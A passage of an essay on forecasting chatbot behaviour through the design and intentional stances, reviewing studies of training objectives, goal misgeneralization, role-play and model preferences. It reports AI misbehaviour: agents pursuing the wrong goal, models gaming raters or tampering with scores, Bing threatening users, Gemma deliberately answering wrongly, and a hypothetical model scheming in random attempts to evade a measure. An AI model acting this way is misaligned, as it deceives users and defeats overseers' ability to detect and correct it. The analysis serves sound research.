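Thompson then searched for the cells that mattered by fixing each cell's output at a constant value and checking whether performance suffered. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered. Some of these had no connected path to the output. One was important even though no neighboring cell used its output. Thompson suggested that such cells influenced their neighbors through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

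The chip's designers meant its cells to handle only 0s and 1s, and human engineers divide a circuit into parts and restrict how the parts affect one another so that they can understand it. The search followed neither practice. Predicting this circuit from the chip designers' intentions would have meant dismissing the unconnected cells as useless, whereas considering only the purpose of the whole circuit would have been enough to predict its output correctly under ordinary conditions.

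The experiment is a good test of the argument from selection to function. The highest-scoring circuit in the initial batch gave a constant 5 volts whatever the input, and got its score only because of measurement noise. So the procedure kept whatever scored well, even by luck. Some parts of the final circuit were also not there for their effect on the score, since 68 cells could be held constant without harming performance. Nor did a good score always mean that a circuit did what Thompson intended. Before he corrected the scoring for small measurement effects, useless circuits that passed the input straight to the output scored well enough to trap the search.

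Much of the circuit's behavior also could not be predicted from its purpose. The scoring allowed either tone to be the one with the high voltage, and the output was mostly high for the 1 kHz tone after 1,400 rounds but low for it by round 2,800. When the circuit was given other tones, its output was steady below 1.6 kHz and above 4.5 kHz, and flickered between the two voltages at frequencies in between. The circuit worked perfectly across the roughly 10°C range in which it had evolved, but made mistakes when Thompson warmed it to 43°C or cooled it to 23.5°C. When he moved it to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 percent.

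A trained network's mechanisms are less closely tied to one piece of hardware. Training works on arithmetic that developers can run on many machines, so a network wouldn't ordinarily come to depend on stray coupling inside a particular chip. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* compares unconstrained circuit evolution to tinkering, and notes that it doesn't restrict components to particular functional roles. Training doesn't restrict a network's neurons to roles that engineers have in mind either, which is one reason a forecaster shouldn't expect each neuron to have a job she can name.

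### Why the birds lay four eggs

Dennett grants Gould and Lewontin that a biologist can always invent an adaptive story and that a plausible story proves nothing. He still defends assuming good design as a way to find things out. Suppose some birds lay four eggs. A biologist who assumes that four is best asks what would make three too few and five too many. She makes calculations about energy, food and the chicks' chances of survival, and derives predictions from them. If a prediction fails, she looks for something she has left out instead of concluding that the bird is badly designed. Dennett thinks she learns little when every prediction succeeds, because failed predictions point to the missing factor.

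This method would have worked well in Thompson's case. If an engineer had assumed that the circuit was good at its job, and found that holding an unconnected cell constant ruined the circuit, they would have looked for a hidden connection.

A biologist who always looks for a missing factor never has to give up the assumption of good design, so her revised explanation might be only a new excuse. It deserves credit if it predicts something she hasn't yet observed, such as how many eggs the birds will lay in a year when food is scarce. The same test applies to a forecaster who changes her mind about what a chatbot's habit is for.

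Dennett and Millikan disagree about how much history matters. Dennett thinks people often judge functions more reliably when they ignore the fossil record, or an artifact's research and development record, and look at what the thing does well. Millikan thinks a history of selection is what makes something a function. Biologists can rarely settle by experiment what a trait was selected for, because they can't rerun a species' evolution. With a chatbot, developers can repeat the training and leave out the conversations with self-described experts. If the new chatbot still agreed that Bergen was the capital, those conversations would not be the explanation.

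Fully retraining the largest networks is very expensive, and outsiders seldom have the training data. They usually have to follow Dennett's advice by guessing what a behavior is good for and checking what else the guess predicts.

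## Forecasting behavior from the training objective

Outsiders can rarely repeat a chatbot's training, but they usually know roughly what the training was for. A language model starts by learning to predict each token from the ones before it (autoregression), mostly in text from the Internet. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used this fact to predict which simple puzzles GPT-4 would get wrong. Their method, which they call the teleological approach, is a form of the design stance, with the training objective as the purpose.

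### From a purpose to its errors

The forecaster first identifies the training objective, the data and the limits of the architecture. She then asks how an ideal solution to that problem would behave, and looks for tasks where that behavior differs from what users want. She predicts more errors on those tasks and tests the prediction.

Biologists reason the same way. Clark's nutcrackers store thousands of seeds each year and have to find them again, while scrub jays depend much less on stored seeds. Someone who knew this but nothing about the birds' brains could predict that nutcrackers would do better on tests of spatial memory, and they do.

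The resulting predictions are comparative. McCoy and colleagues claim that some tasks are harder for language models than others, not that models can't do the harder ones. To test this, a researcher has to present the easier and harder tasks in the same way and choose questions difficult enough that the model makes some mistakes. This is why McCoy and colleagues used odd puzzles, such as ciphers and reversed sentences.

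### Why the answer's probability matters

A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?" The best-known version online is rot-13, which uses a shift of 13 and is often used to hide spoilers. Each message has only one correct decoding, so it shouldn't matter whether the hidden sentence is common.

McCoy and colleagues predicted that it would matter, using Bayes' rule. An ideal predictor picks the output with the highest probability given the input, and that is the output with the highest value of

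P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor measures how well a candidate answer accounts for the coded message, and the second is how probable the answer is as a piece of text. If the predictor models the cipher perfectly, the first factor is zero for every wrong answer, so the second makes no difference. But a network learns the cipher imperfectly from examples, so the first factor stays slightly above zero for some wrong answers, and one that is a common sentence can score higher than the correct answer.

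In one test, the hidden sentence was "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons." Suppose that "changed" is 100 times as probable as "chanted" in that sentence, and that the network's estimate of the first factor is 0.9 for "chanted" and 0.05 for "changed". Multiplying the two factors gives a ratio of 0.9 to 5, so the network would answer "changed", which is wrong. If it decoded the cipher more accurately, with estimates of 0.99 and 0.005, the ratio would be 0.99 to 0.5 and it would answer correctly. These numbers are invented, but GPT-4 did answer "changed". The argument is about the problem the network has to solve, and McCoy and colleagues don't claim that it calculates the two factors separately.

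By the same reasoning, a network should do worse on tasks it rarely met in training, even when they are no more complicated than common ones, because it will have worse estimates for them. It should sometimes do worse on rare inputs too, but this effect should be weaker because networks can often handle inputs they haven't seen. A rare input should cause serious trouble only when the network has to remember something about that particular input.

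### What GPT-4 got wrong

To vary the probability of the answers, McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site. They made less probable versions by replacing some words with unlikely ones, and very improbable versions by shuffling the words of those. They tested rare tasks by comparing them with common ones of similar difficulty. These were some of the results for GPT-4 as it was in mid-2023:

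| Task | Common or probable case | Rare or improbable case |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | Probable sentence: 51% | Improbable sentence: 13% |
| Restore a reversed sentence | Probable sentence: 97% | Improbable sentence: 53% |
| Decode a shift cipher | Shift of 3: 76% | Shift of 2: 2% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order: 80% | Reverse order: 32% |
| Calculate | Multiply by 9/5, add 32: 33% | Multiply by 7/5, add 31: 0% |
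| Give a public figure's birthday | Often mentioned online: 99% | Seldom mentioned: 23% |

The common calculation converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, so explanations of ciphers often use it as well.

Two comparisons suggest that the rare tasks weren't simply harder. Web pages mention alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but they mention ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 scored 82 percent when sorting numbers in ascending order and 80 percent in descending order, so reversing an order isn't always difficult for it.

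The other comparison is between encoding and decoding in rot-13, which are the same operation because 13 is half of the alphabet's 26 letters. GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of the probable sentences but encoded only 21 percent of them. Decoding produces ordinary English, while encoding produces strings of letters that hardly ever occur in text.

GPT-4 was also better at counting to common numbers. It correctly answered 30 for a list of 30 letters, but gave the same answer for a list of 29. The number 30 is much more common in text than 29. To rule out an effect of size, McCoy and colleagues compared numbers at least twice as common as the two on either side with those neighbors. The average size was the same, but accuracy was much higher for the common numbers. The published version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), also tested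 Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0, and often found spikes in accuracy at multiples of ten.

These results would surprise someone who predicted GPT-4 as if it were a person, because a person who can decode a shift of 3 presumably knows the method and can decode a shift of 2. Knowing the objective also improves a forecaster's score. If half of the rot-13 messages hid probable sentences and half hid improbable ones, someone who knew only GPT-4's overall accuracy of 32 percent would have an expected log loss of about 0.63 nats per message, compared with about 0.54 for someone who knew the accuracy for each type. But a forecaster can predict only which accuracy is higher from the objective, and someone had to measure the actual values of 51 and 13 percent.

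Some results fit the theory less well. Rot-13 is by far the most common shift in the web text that McCoy and colleagues examined, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. They suggest that GPT-4's training data may have differed from their sample. Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, as if it had learned a more general method. McCoy and colleagues also concede that any system that models the distribution of text would probably favor likely answers. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for the influence of the training text's statistics than for the influence of next-token prediction in particular.

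### Reasoning models

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in a long chain of thought before answering. This training rewards some outcomes and adjusts the weights to make the actions that led to them more likely. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their tests on o1. o1 did much better than earlier models, but it still decoded only 47 percent of the least probable sentences, compared with 92 percent of the most probable.

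At first, o1 showed almost no gap between common and rare tasks, but it was getting nearly everything right, which could have hidden a difference. When McCoy and colleagues made the sorting task harder by using only words that begin with "i", o1 again did better in alphabetical order than in reverse order. It also used far more tokens to form acronyms from the second letters of words than from the first letters, although its accuracy was almost perfect on both. The number of tokens a model uses can therefore reveal a difficulty that its accuracy doesn't.

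McCoy and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The model may drift toward probable text as it writes its chain of thought, or it may judge an answer more plausible because it is probable text. Something like the second happened when Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, asked the reasoning model QwQ-32B to decode nonsense words. It often doubted its answers because they weren't English, and reached its token limit without giving a final one. DeepSeek-R1, which they tried on only one text, had the same doubts but eventually got the answer right.

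They instead attribute such failures to models memorizing the coded forms of common words. At a shift of 3, GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, decoded all of their English texts but only 28 percent of the nonsense ones. Either explanation would account for that gap. Memorization doesn't explain as well why GPT-4 so often replaced an unlikely word with a similar, likelier one, an error the Bayesian argument predicts.

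*Sequential Enumeration in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zorzi and Testolin, 2025) tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on counting letters and words. None could do it reliably unless told to count explicitly, though the errors of GPT-5 and Gemini were fairly small. Every target number was a multiple of ten, so the experiment can't show whether these models are still more accurate at 30 than at 29. Adding lists of 29 and 31 would be a simple test. These studies leave it unclear how much the probability of an answer affects accuracy in the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026.

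The forecaster also needs to know whether a chatbot can run programs. GPT-4o's code for Musawi and Lu's ciphers always worked, whatever the text or shift, even though its direct answers were often wrong. If a chatbot writes and runs such a program, the forecaster has no reason to expect it to do worse on nonsense text.

### The coin at the end of the level

Forecasting from the objective is hardest when several solutions satisfy it equally well. CoinRun, a simple video game, is the standard example. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to test how well agents handle levels they haven't seen. The agent starts at the far left, avoids obstacles and receives a reward only for collecting a coin, which is always at the far right.

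A forecaster who knew that the coin was the only source of reward would probably predict that a trained agent would look for it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested this by moving the coin to random reachable places. The agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It was still good at avoiding enemies and obstacles, so it had kept its skill but had learned something other than what the reward was meant to teach.

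In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" led to the same reward. Even a hundred thousand such levels could not have distinguished the two goals.

Counting coins isn't enough to find out which goal the agent learned, because an agent running to the right will pick up many coins that happen to be in its way. In a later experiment, described in *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin at the end collected it in 59.13 percent of levels where the coin might be elsewhere. A baseline agent collected it in 55.50 percent, and the small difference could have come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. A better test would use levels in which the coin and the end are in different directions.

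More varied training can separate the goal of reaching the coin from the goal of reaching the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that when the coin could appear anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training, the agent also learned to find coins placed elsewhere. An agent that only ran to the end would sometimes have missed the reward. A forecaster should therefore list the goals that could have earned the reward and check whether any training cases distinguish them. If none do, the objective gives her no reason to prefer one, and she should divide her probability among them until she has other evidence.

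### Does an agent want its reward?

Even an agent that always went for the coin wouldn't necessarily want reward. Alex Turner argued in his 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* that people confuse what reward does to an agent with what the agent tries to get. In CoinRun, reward is a number that the training program uses to adjust the network's weights. The network takes the screen image as input and outputs a move. If running right leads to a coin, the program strengthens whatever in the network produced the running. This process doesn't require the network to have any concept of reward.

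Suppose raters give high scores to a chatbot's polite replies. On Turner's view, training may produce a habit of politeness without any desire for high scores. The forecaster would then expect the chatbot to stay polite when nobody is scoring it. She also wouldn't expect it to tamper with its scores given the chance, unless training had strengthened something that leads to tampering. Someone who thought the chatbot wanted high scores would expect it to tamper.

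One reply is that training could favor networks that do want high scores. Raters make mistakes, such as rewarding a confident but false answer. In those cases, a network that worked out what raters like and aimed for it would score higher than one that aimed to be accurate. If training were long and varied enough, this advantage might add up. But a network with a collection of habits that suited the raters could earn the same scores without wanting them, so the reply shows that a desire for reward is possible, but not that it is likely.

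A second reply is that Turner's argument has much less force for systems designed to pursue predicted reward. These systems learn to predict how much reward each action will bring, and a search procedure picks the action with the highest prediction. Most chatbots don't choose their words this way. A forecaster can't tell whether a chatbot wants reward just by knowing that it was trained with reward, so she needs to test it in situations where doing the task well and getting a high score require different actions.

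### Which stage's objective?

Each stage of a chatbot's training has its own objective. Pretraining favors probable text, instruction tuning favors replies like the examples developers chose, and reinforcement learning favors whatever earns reward. McCoy and colleagues began with pretraining because it makes up most of the training, and they guessed that it therefore has the most influence. That may be true of many errors in decoding and counting, but the length of a stage is a poor guide to its influence on other behavior. For example, the comparatively short post-training stages make a network answer questions instead of just continuing the text.

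After testing o1, McCoy and colleagues concluded that a complete analysis has to consider every kind of optimization applied to a system. This is sensible, but it also makes it easier to explain a result after the fact. They had reasons to expect either result from o1, since training on reasoning might have removed its sensitivity to probability and training on text might have preserved it. The sensitivity remained, which a forecaster can attribute to pretraining, but she could also have attributed its disappearance to the reasoning stage. The o1 results are good evidence about o1 but a much weaker test of the theory than the original experiments, where the theory clearly favored one outcome.

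The forecaster should therefore say in advance which training stage she expects to matter for each question. She can reasonably start with the objective of the latest stage whose training cases resembled the one she has to predict, and fall back on pretraining for unfamiliar cases. For example, she would use the post-training objective to predict an assistant's response to an ordinary request, and the pretraining objective to predict its mistakes on an obscure cipher. This rule can fail because training on a narrow set of examples sometimes changes behavior in cases very unlike them.

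Comparing models that went through different training stages also helps. Musawi and Lu compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary chatbot of the same size. With a shift of 3, the reasoning model encoded 20 percent of the English texts correctly and the ordinary one encoded none. But when decoding nonsense, the ordinary model scored 8 percent and the reasoning model scored zero, after questioning its own answers until it ran out of tokens. There were only 25 texts of each kind, so the second difference is only two texts. A forecaster who considered only that the extra training was meant to improve reasoning would have expected the model to do better on both tasks.

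## Forecasting behavior from beliefs, goals and character

Like Dennett's chess player, a forecaster who uses the intentional stance to predict a chatbot picks an agent, attributes to it beliefs and desires that suit its situation, and expects it to act on them.

The chess player didn't have to think about which agent to pick, because the machine was the only candidate. With a chatbot, picking the agent is the hardest step. The forecaster could pick the network itself, the assistant character, or a role the chatbot takes up in a single conversation. These can have different beliefs and desires, and so lead to different forecasts.

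### A sailor with chest pain

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to play a ship's surgeon in 1805. After twenty exchanges about scurvy and storms, the user writes, "Surgeon, my chest is tight and my left arm has gone numb." Will the chatbot tell the user to call an ambulance?

If the agent is the surgeon, he believes he is at sea in 1805 and wants to keep the crew alive, so he will probably bleed the patient and give him laudanum.

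The assistant character knows that this is a story, but also that a real person is typing and that these are symptoms of a heart attack. It wants to help and to avoid harm, and interrupting a story does much less harm than ignoring an emergency. So the forecaster would expect it to step out of the story, at least for a sentence, and urge the user to call for help if the symptoms are real.

It is harder to say what the network believes or wants. The usual suggestion is that it wants to continue the text in the most probable way. A network that has only been pretrained would then produce the surgeon's answer and perhaps the sailor's next line, since stories continue after one character speaks. After post-training, the most probable continuation depends on what post-training reinforced, so the forecaster has to return to the design stance to identify that continuation.

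A forecaster who isn't sure which agent will determine the reply can weight each agent's prediction by her confidence in that agent. Suppose she is 80 percent confident in the assistant and 20 percent in the surgeon, and thinks the assistant would mention an ambulance with probability 0.95 and the surgeon with probability 0.02. Her forecast is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.02, or about 0.76. If the reply stays in 1805 and doesn't mention an ambulance, Bayes' rule raises her confidence in the surgeon to 0.83, and she should expect him to answer the next message too.

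For most messages, treating the model as the surgeon or as the assistant leads to the same forecast. If the sailor had complained of a splinter, the assistant would have had no reason to interrupt, and both forecasts would have been that the surgeon pulls it out. A test made up only of such messages couldn't show which forecast is better, just as CoinRun levels with the coin always at the far end can't show whether an agent is pursuing the coin or just heading for the far end.

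### Useful shorthand

The case for treating chatbots as agents is mainly practical. Users predict chatbots all the time by attributing beliefs and goals to them, while knowing about graphics chips and network layers doesn't help anyone word a request. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who gets bad advice from Google's Gemini. She guesses without effort that Gemini thinks her project uses one software tool when it uses another, so she knows to add the correction to her prompt and try again.

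The intentional stance is not always the best one for language models. For example, it would have led to bad forecasts of how GPT-4 handled shift ciphers. Beliefs are easy to attribute, but that is not much evidence that the attributions will predict well. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes how people who watched a classic animation of moving triangles and circles saw pursuit, fear and escape.

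Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, accepts describing machines as having beliefs when this is a shorthand. Saying that a phone thinks it is in the car park does no harm, because nobody takes it literally. But he worries that language models behave so much like people that users forget they are using a shorthand and assume the models share the rest of human psychology.

In his example, Alice asks both her friend Bob and a simple question-answering system which country is south of Rwanda, and both answer Burundi. Bob knows that Alice is asking, knows a lot about her and intends to inform her. The system has no such intention and doesn't know that anyone will read its answer. A forecaster who treats the two alike will predict this answer correctly but could get the next one wrong, for example by expecting the system, like Bob, to leave out what Alice already knows.

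Shanahan also separates the bare network from the whole system built around it. The network models which words tend to follow which. He argues that knowing "Burundi" tends to follow a certain phrase is not the same as knowing where Burundi is. He thinks we can sensibly ask whether the whole system has beliefs, but that a simple question-answering system has none because it can't check its words against anything outside them. Many chatbots can now search the web and run programs, so his reason applies less clearly to them.

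### Playing a part

A few months later, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, kept the vocabulary of beliefs and goals without taking it literally by applying it to the character that a chatbot is playing. They call the network, together with the program that picks tokens from its probabilities, a "simulator" that has no beliefs or goals of its own but produces characters that can appear to have them.

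"Role play with large language models" compares a chatbot to an improvising performer because the chatbot doesn't settle on one character in advance. The paper illustrates this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks yes-or-no questions about it, then gives up and asks what it was. The chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits, because it never chose one at the start. A forecaster who assumed that it had, and was certain it would name the same object again, would have an infinite log loss if it named a different one.

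The forecast changes if the chatbot can write private notes. Shanahan and colleagues point out that the chatbot could record an object in a hidden monologue at the start. If a reasoning model wrote "teapot" in its chain of thought and the program kept the note, the forecaster should expect "teapot" every time.

Role-play can also help predict false statements. Suppose a chatbot's training data ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, and it can't look anything up or find out the date. Asked who the world champions are, it may well say France, the winners in 2018. Someone playing a knowledgeable person from before the 2022 final would give the same answer. The forecaster can therefore assign the assistant the beliefs of a well-read person on the day its training data ended.

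Shanahan and colleagues concentrate on networks that have not yet had reinforcement learning, so their account may fit a modern assistant less closely. It also leaves the forecaster with many possible roles to choose from. In February 2023, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine threatened some users and declared its love for others. Shanahan and colleagues attribute such episodes to stock characters in the training text, such as the rejected lover and the AI that turns on people to protect itself. This explanation is plausible, but stories contain characters who do almost anything, so to make a forecast, someone must still predict from the start of a conversation which role the network will play next.

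Whether a chatbot "really" has the goals of the character it plays can make little difference to what happens. If it can send email, a message it writes while playing a vengeful AI reaches the recipient just as a sincere one would. Shanahan and colleagues concede that the distinction between playing a character and having its goals then starts to look moot.

### Beliefs without goals

A forecaster can attribute beliefs and goals separately. *Making the “stance” explicit*, a short essay on Dennett's scheme, suggests that networks that have only been pretrained are easier to predict from beliefs than from goals.

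Suppose a network trained to predict the next token receives the opening of a letter that contains "colour" and "whilst". A forecaster who assumes the network believes the writer is British can predict that the continuation will contain "organise" rather than "organize", and "petrol" rather than "gas". Adding that the network wants to predict the next token well doesn't improve her forecast, because it only restates the training objective.

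A skeptic could derive the same forecasts from the training objective, because British spellings occur together in text, but would need a separate statistic for each word, whereas attributing to the model the belief that the writer is British covers them all. The suggestion rests on one person's experience with these models. It would be easy to test by comparing a forecaster who may attribute only beliefs with one who may also attribute goals.

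### What philosophers require of a belief

Philosophers disagree about whether predicting a system's behavior well from beliefs and desires is enough to show that it has them. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) compare the main theories by applying them to language agents, programs that store observations, plans and goals as written sentences and use a language model to form plans.

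One example is a group of agents living in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met every resident, invited them and asked what activities they would like. An observer who didn't know about the goal would see a long list of conversations with little to connect them.

Interpretationists, such as Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if its behavior makes sense as rational given them. Dennett also requires the attribution to explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact would, which excludes thermometers. Some dispositionalists reach a similar result. For Robert Stalnaker, believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. The party planner counts as having beliefs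 on either view.

Other philosophers set stricter conditions for belief and desire. Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that belief also involves dispositions to have conscious experiences, so a system without consciousness could at most be a borderline believer. On the hedonic theory, desiring something means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case. Representationalists, who are probably the majority among philosophers of mind, require a believer to have a suitable internal structure. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that almost all the theories they consider allow language agents to have beliefs and desires.

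Much of this dispute makes no difference to a forecaster. Davidson and Schwitzgebel could agree about everything the party planner will do and still disagree about whether it is a full believer. Representationalism is more useful to the forecaster, because she can change a stored sentence. If she deletes the party from the planner's file, the invitations should stop. A bare network has no such file, so anyone looking for its beliefs would have to search its activations.

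### When a prompt changes the belief

Smith and colleagues take Dennett's pragmatic view of belief but doubt that forecasters can easily apply it to chatbots. Knowing two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions helps us infer the third. We can usually guess what an animal wants, such as food or safety, and then infer its beliefs from its actions. With a chatbot, both the beliefs and the desires are uncertain. We can't treat its training objective as a desire, just as we can't assume that animals think about passing on their genes because evolution selected them for it.

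We can catch a person in a lie by watching what they do, but in ordinary conversation a chatbot only writes. If it makes two contradictory statements, it may be unclear which one expresses its belief.

Prompts can also change what a model seems to believe, which makes its behavior harder to predict. One of the two kinds of prompt that Smith and colleagues compared came from MASK, a set of scenarios used to measure how readily models lie. In one scenario, a secret agent guarding documents under the White House has to tell the President whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, but it also described the agent snapping to attention and feeling a rush of adrenaline, so it seemed to be writing fiction. After scenarios like this, Smith and colleagues told the model that it could stop role-playing and asked it about itself. It almost always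 went back to describing itself as Gemini.

The other kind of prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from a different company. Smith and colleagues found it very hard to get Gemini to drop this identity without convincing evidence or prompts close to jailbreaks. They think the prompt had changed what Gemini believed about itself. They doubt that Gemini was only following instructions, because the effect disappeared when the prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen" or named a much less plausible character. This is evidence against simple obedience, but training could still have taught Gemini to treat "You are" as a stricter instruction than "Pretend you are".

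The scenarios' plausibility may explain part of the difference. Smith and colleagues asked models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use, and most rated the MASK scenarios much less plausible than prompts from actual applications. When asked to guess the job of the person who wrote a MASK prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro often answered "AI safety researcher". But the questions may have drawn attention to how artificial the scenarios were, so these answers don't show what the models assumed while responding to the scenarios.

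A forecaster can use the difference between belief and role-play without deciding what Gemini believed, because the two differ in how long a claim should last. A claim that belongs to a role should disappear when the user ends the game, while one that comes from a change in the model's beliefs should persist and turn up in other answers too. But both readings fit everything the chatbot says before the user ends the game.

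Sometimes a model's reply contains enough detail to count against one explanation of its behavior. Smith and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model, a multiple-choice question about viruses. They warned in the prompt that a correct answer would help the user build a biological weapon, and told the model to respond with one letter. The model frequently gave a wrong letter, then often announced that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. The wrong letter alone looks like an attempt to deceive the user, but someone who attributed a wish to deceive would not have predicted the announcement. The replies fit better with a wish to refuse combined with a wish to follow the one-letter instruction, though Smith and colleagues allow that the model may have been trying to deceive and been bad at it.

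### Consistent preferences and shifting answers

Learning a chatbot's goals from one set of questions helps predict its answers to another only if those goals don't change with every prompt. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found more consistency than many people expected. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question in both orders and combined the results into a probability that the model prefers one outcome to the other.

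One sign that a model's preferences are consistent is that they don't form cycles, such as preferring a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a holiday and a holiday to a parrot. A model that chose by coin flip would produce a cycle in a quarter of all groups of three outcomes. The largest models did so in less than 1 percent.

Mazeika and colleagues then tried to summarize each model's choices. They gave every outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and assumed that

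P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the average utilities of two outcomes differ by 1 and both variances are 1, for example, the model should choose the better one about 76 percent of the time. With 500 outcomes, there are 124,750 possible pairs but only 1,000 numbers to estimate. If those numbers predict choices that played no part in the estimates, the preferences are a real pattern in Dennett's sense. The fit improved as models got larger.

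These results are good evidence that a forecaster can predict some of a large model's choices from its other choices of the same kind, but weaker evidence about any single reply. If a model always answered "A" to a certain pair, whichever outcome came first, combining the two orders would make it look indifferent. A forecaster who knew the order could predict its choice perfectly, but from the fitted utilities alone she could conclude only that the chances were even. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more consistent across different versions of a question. But they mostly asked models what they preferred, and an assistant might rank outcomes one way in a questionnaire and act differently during a task. A character the model plays, such as the ship's surgeon, might rank them differently again.

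Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, are much more skeptical about questionnaires. They examined studies that use social-science surveys to find out which culture's values a model shares. These studies rely on three assumptions: that the results reflect the model and not the survey's design, that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others, and that a prompt can reliably get a model to represent a particular culture. Khan and colleagues tested all three and concluded that the surveys have significant limitations.

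The two studies are compatible. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over different versions of a question to find a stable ranking, while Khan and colleagues tested whether results hold up when the survey design changes. A forecaster who infers a chatbot's preferences from "A or B" questions can reasonably use them to predict more such answers. Before using them to predict an essay or a decision about someone's money, she should test them on a few cases of that kind.

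### Systematic and random errors

Even the right goals and beliefs predict only what a chatbot tends to do. If it gives a different wrong answer every time, no goal will tell the forecaster which one comes next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error is random in this way. They generally gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

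error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much individual answers differ from that average. Their main measure, "error-incoherence", is variance as a share of total error.

A multiple-choice question with four options shows how this works. Write each answer as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others, and measure error as the squared distance from the correct list. (Hägele and colleagues mainly use a logarithmic version but report similar results with this one.) Three imaginary models would score as follows:

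| Answers over many attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong option | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Each option equally often | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
| Right 90% of the time, otherwise always the same wrong option | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The most accurate of these models has the highest error-incoherence. The measure shows what kind of errors a model makes, not how many.

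Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that was random. When they asked Sonnet 4 an open-ended question about being disconnected, it gave a different response in nearly every sample. A forecaster who attributed to the model either a firm wish to survive or a firm indifference to survival would have predicted those responses badly.

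Harder questions usually take longer, so the effect might have come from difficulty alone. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into those with longer and shorter reasoning than usual for that question. Accuracy was similar in both groups, but errors were considerably more random in the longer attempts. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation: a long chain of reasoning can make more of the answer options seem plausible than a short one can. The pattern would then come from the questions, and we could learn little about the models from it. The correlation is useful for forecasting either way, but the explanation matters when applying it to a new kind of task.

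The effect of model size is less clear. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors on easy questions became less random, while on the hardest questions the random share stayed the same or rose, though the results were noisy. The blogger RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that in most of the experiments larger models were as incoherent as smaller ones or less so. He also objects to the word "incoherent", since a model that hardly ever made mistakes could still get a very high incoherence score. The research team acknowledged that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

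RobertM also complained that the study ignores the possibility of a model that secretly schemes against its developers. Sohl-Dickstein, a member of the team, replied that such a model would consistently cause an outcome its developers didn't want, so its errors would show up as bias. That is right for a model that schemes every time. But if a model schemed in a random tenth of its attempts, perhaps to avoid notice, its errors would be mostly variance, and researchers couldn't use the measure to distinguish it from a careless model.

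The study's tasks also had clear correct answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that training had not given the models a meaningfully wrong objective for those tasks. They expect systematic error to dominate where the training objective is wrong. Their results are a reason to doubt detailed forecasts of how a model will fail on a long, difficult task, but they provide little evidence about a chatbot whose raters rewarded it for agreeing with experts.

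Averaging a model's answers makes the systematic part of its error easier to see. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to the same question, and the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers while the bias stayed the same. A forecaster can similarly take requests like the one she has to predict and run each many times. If the replies agree, she can look for a belief or goal that explains them. If they differ every time, she will do better to forecast how often each kind of reply occurs.

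## Checking forecasts against popular prompting advice

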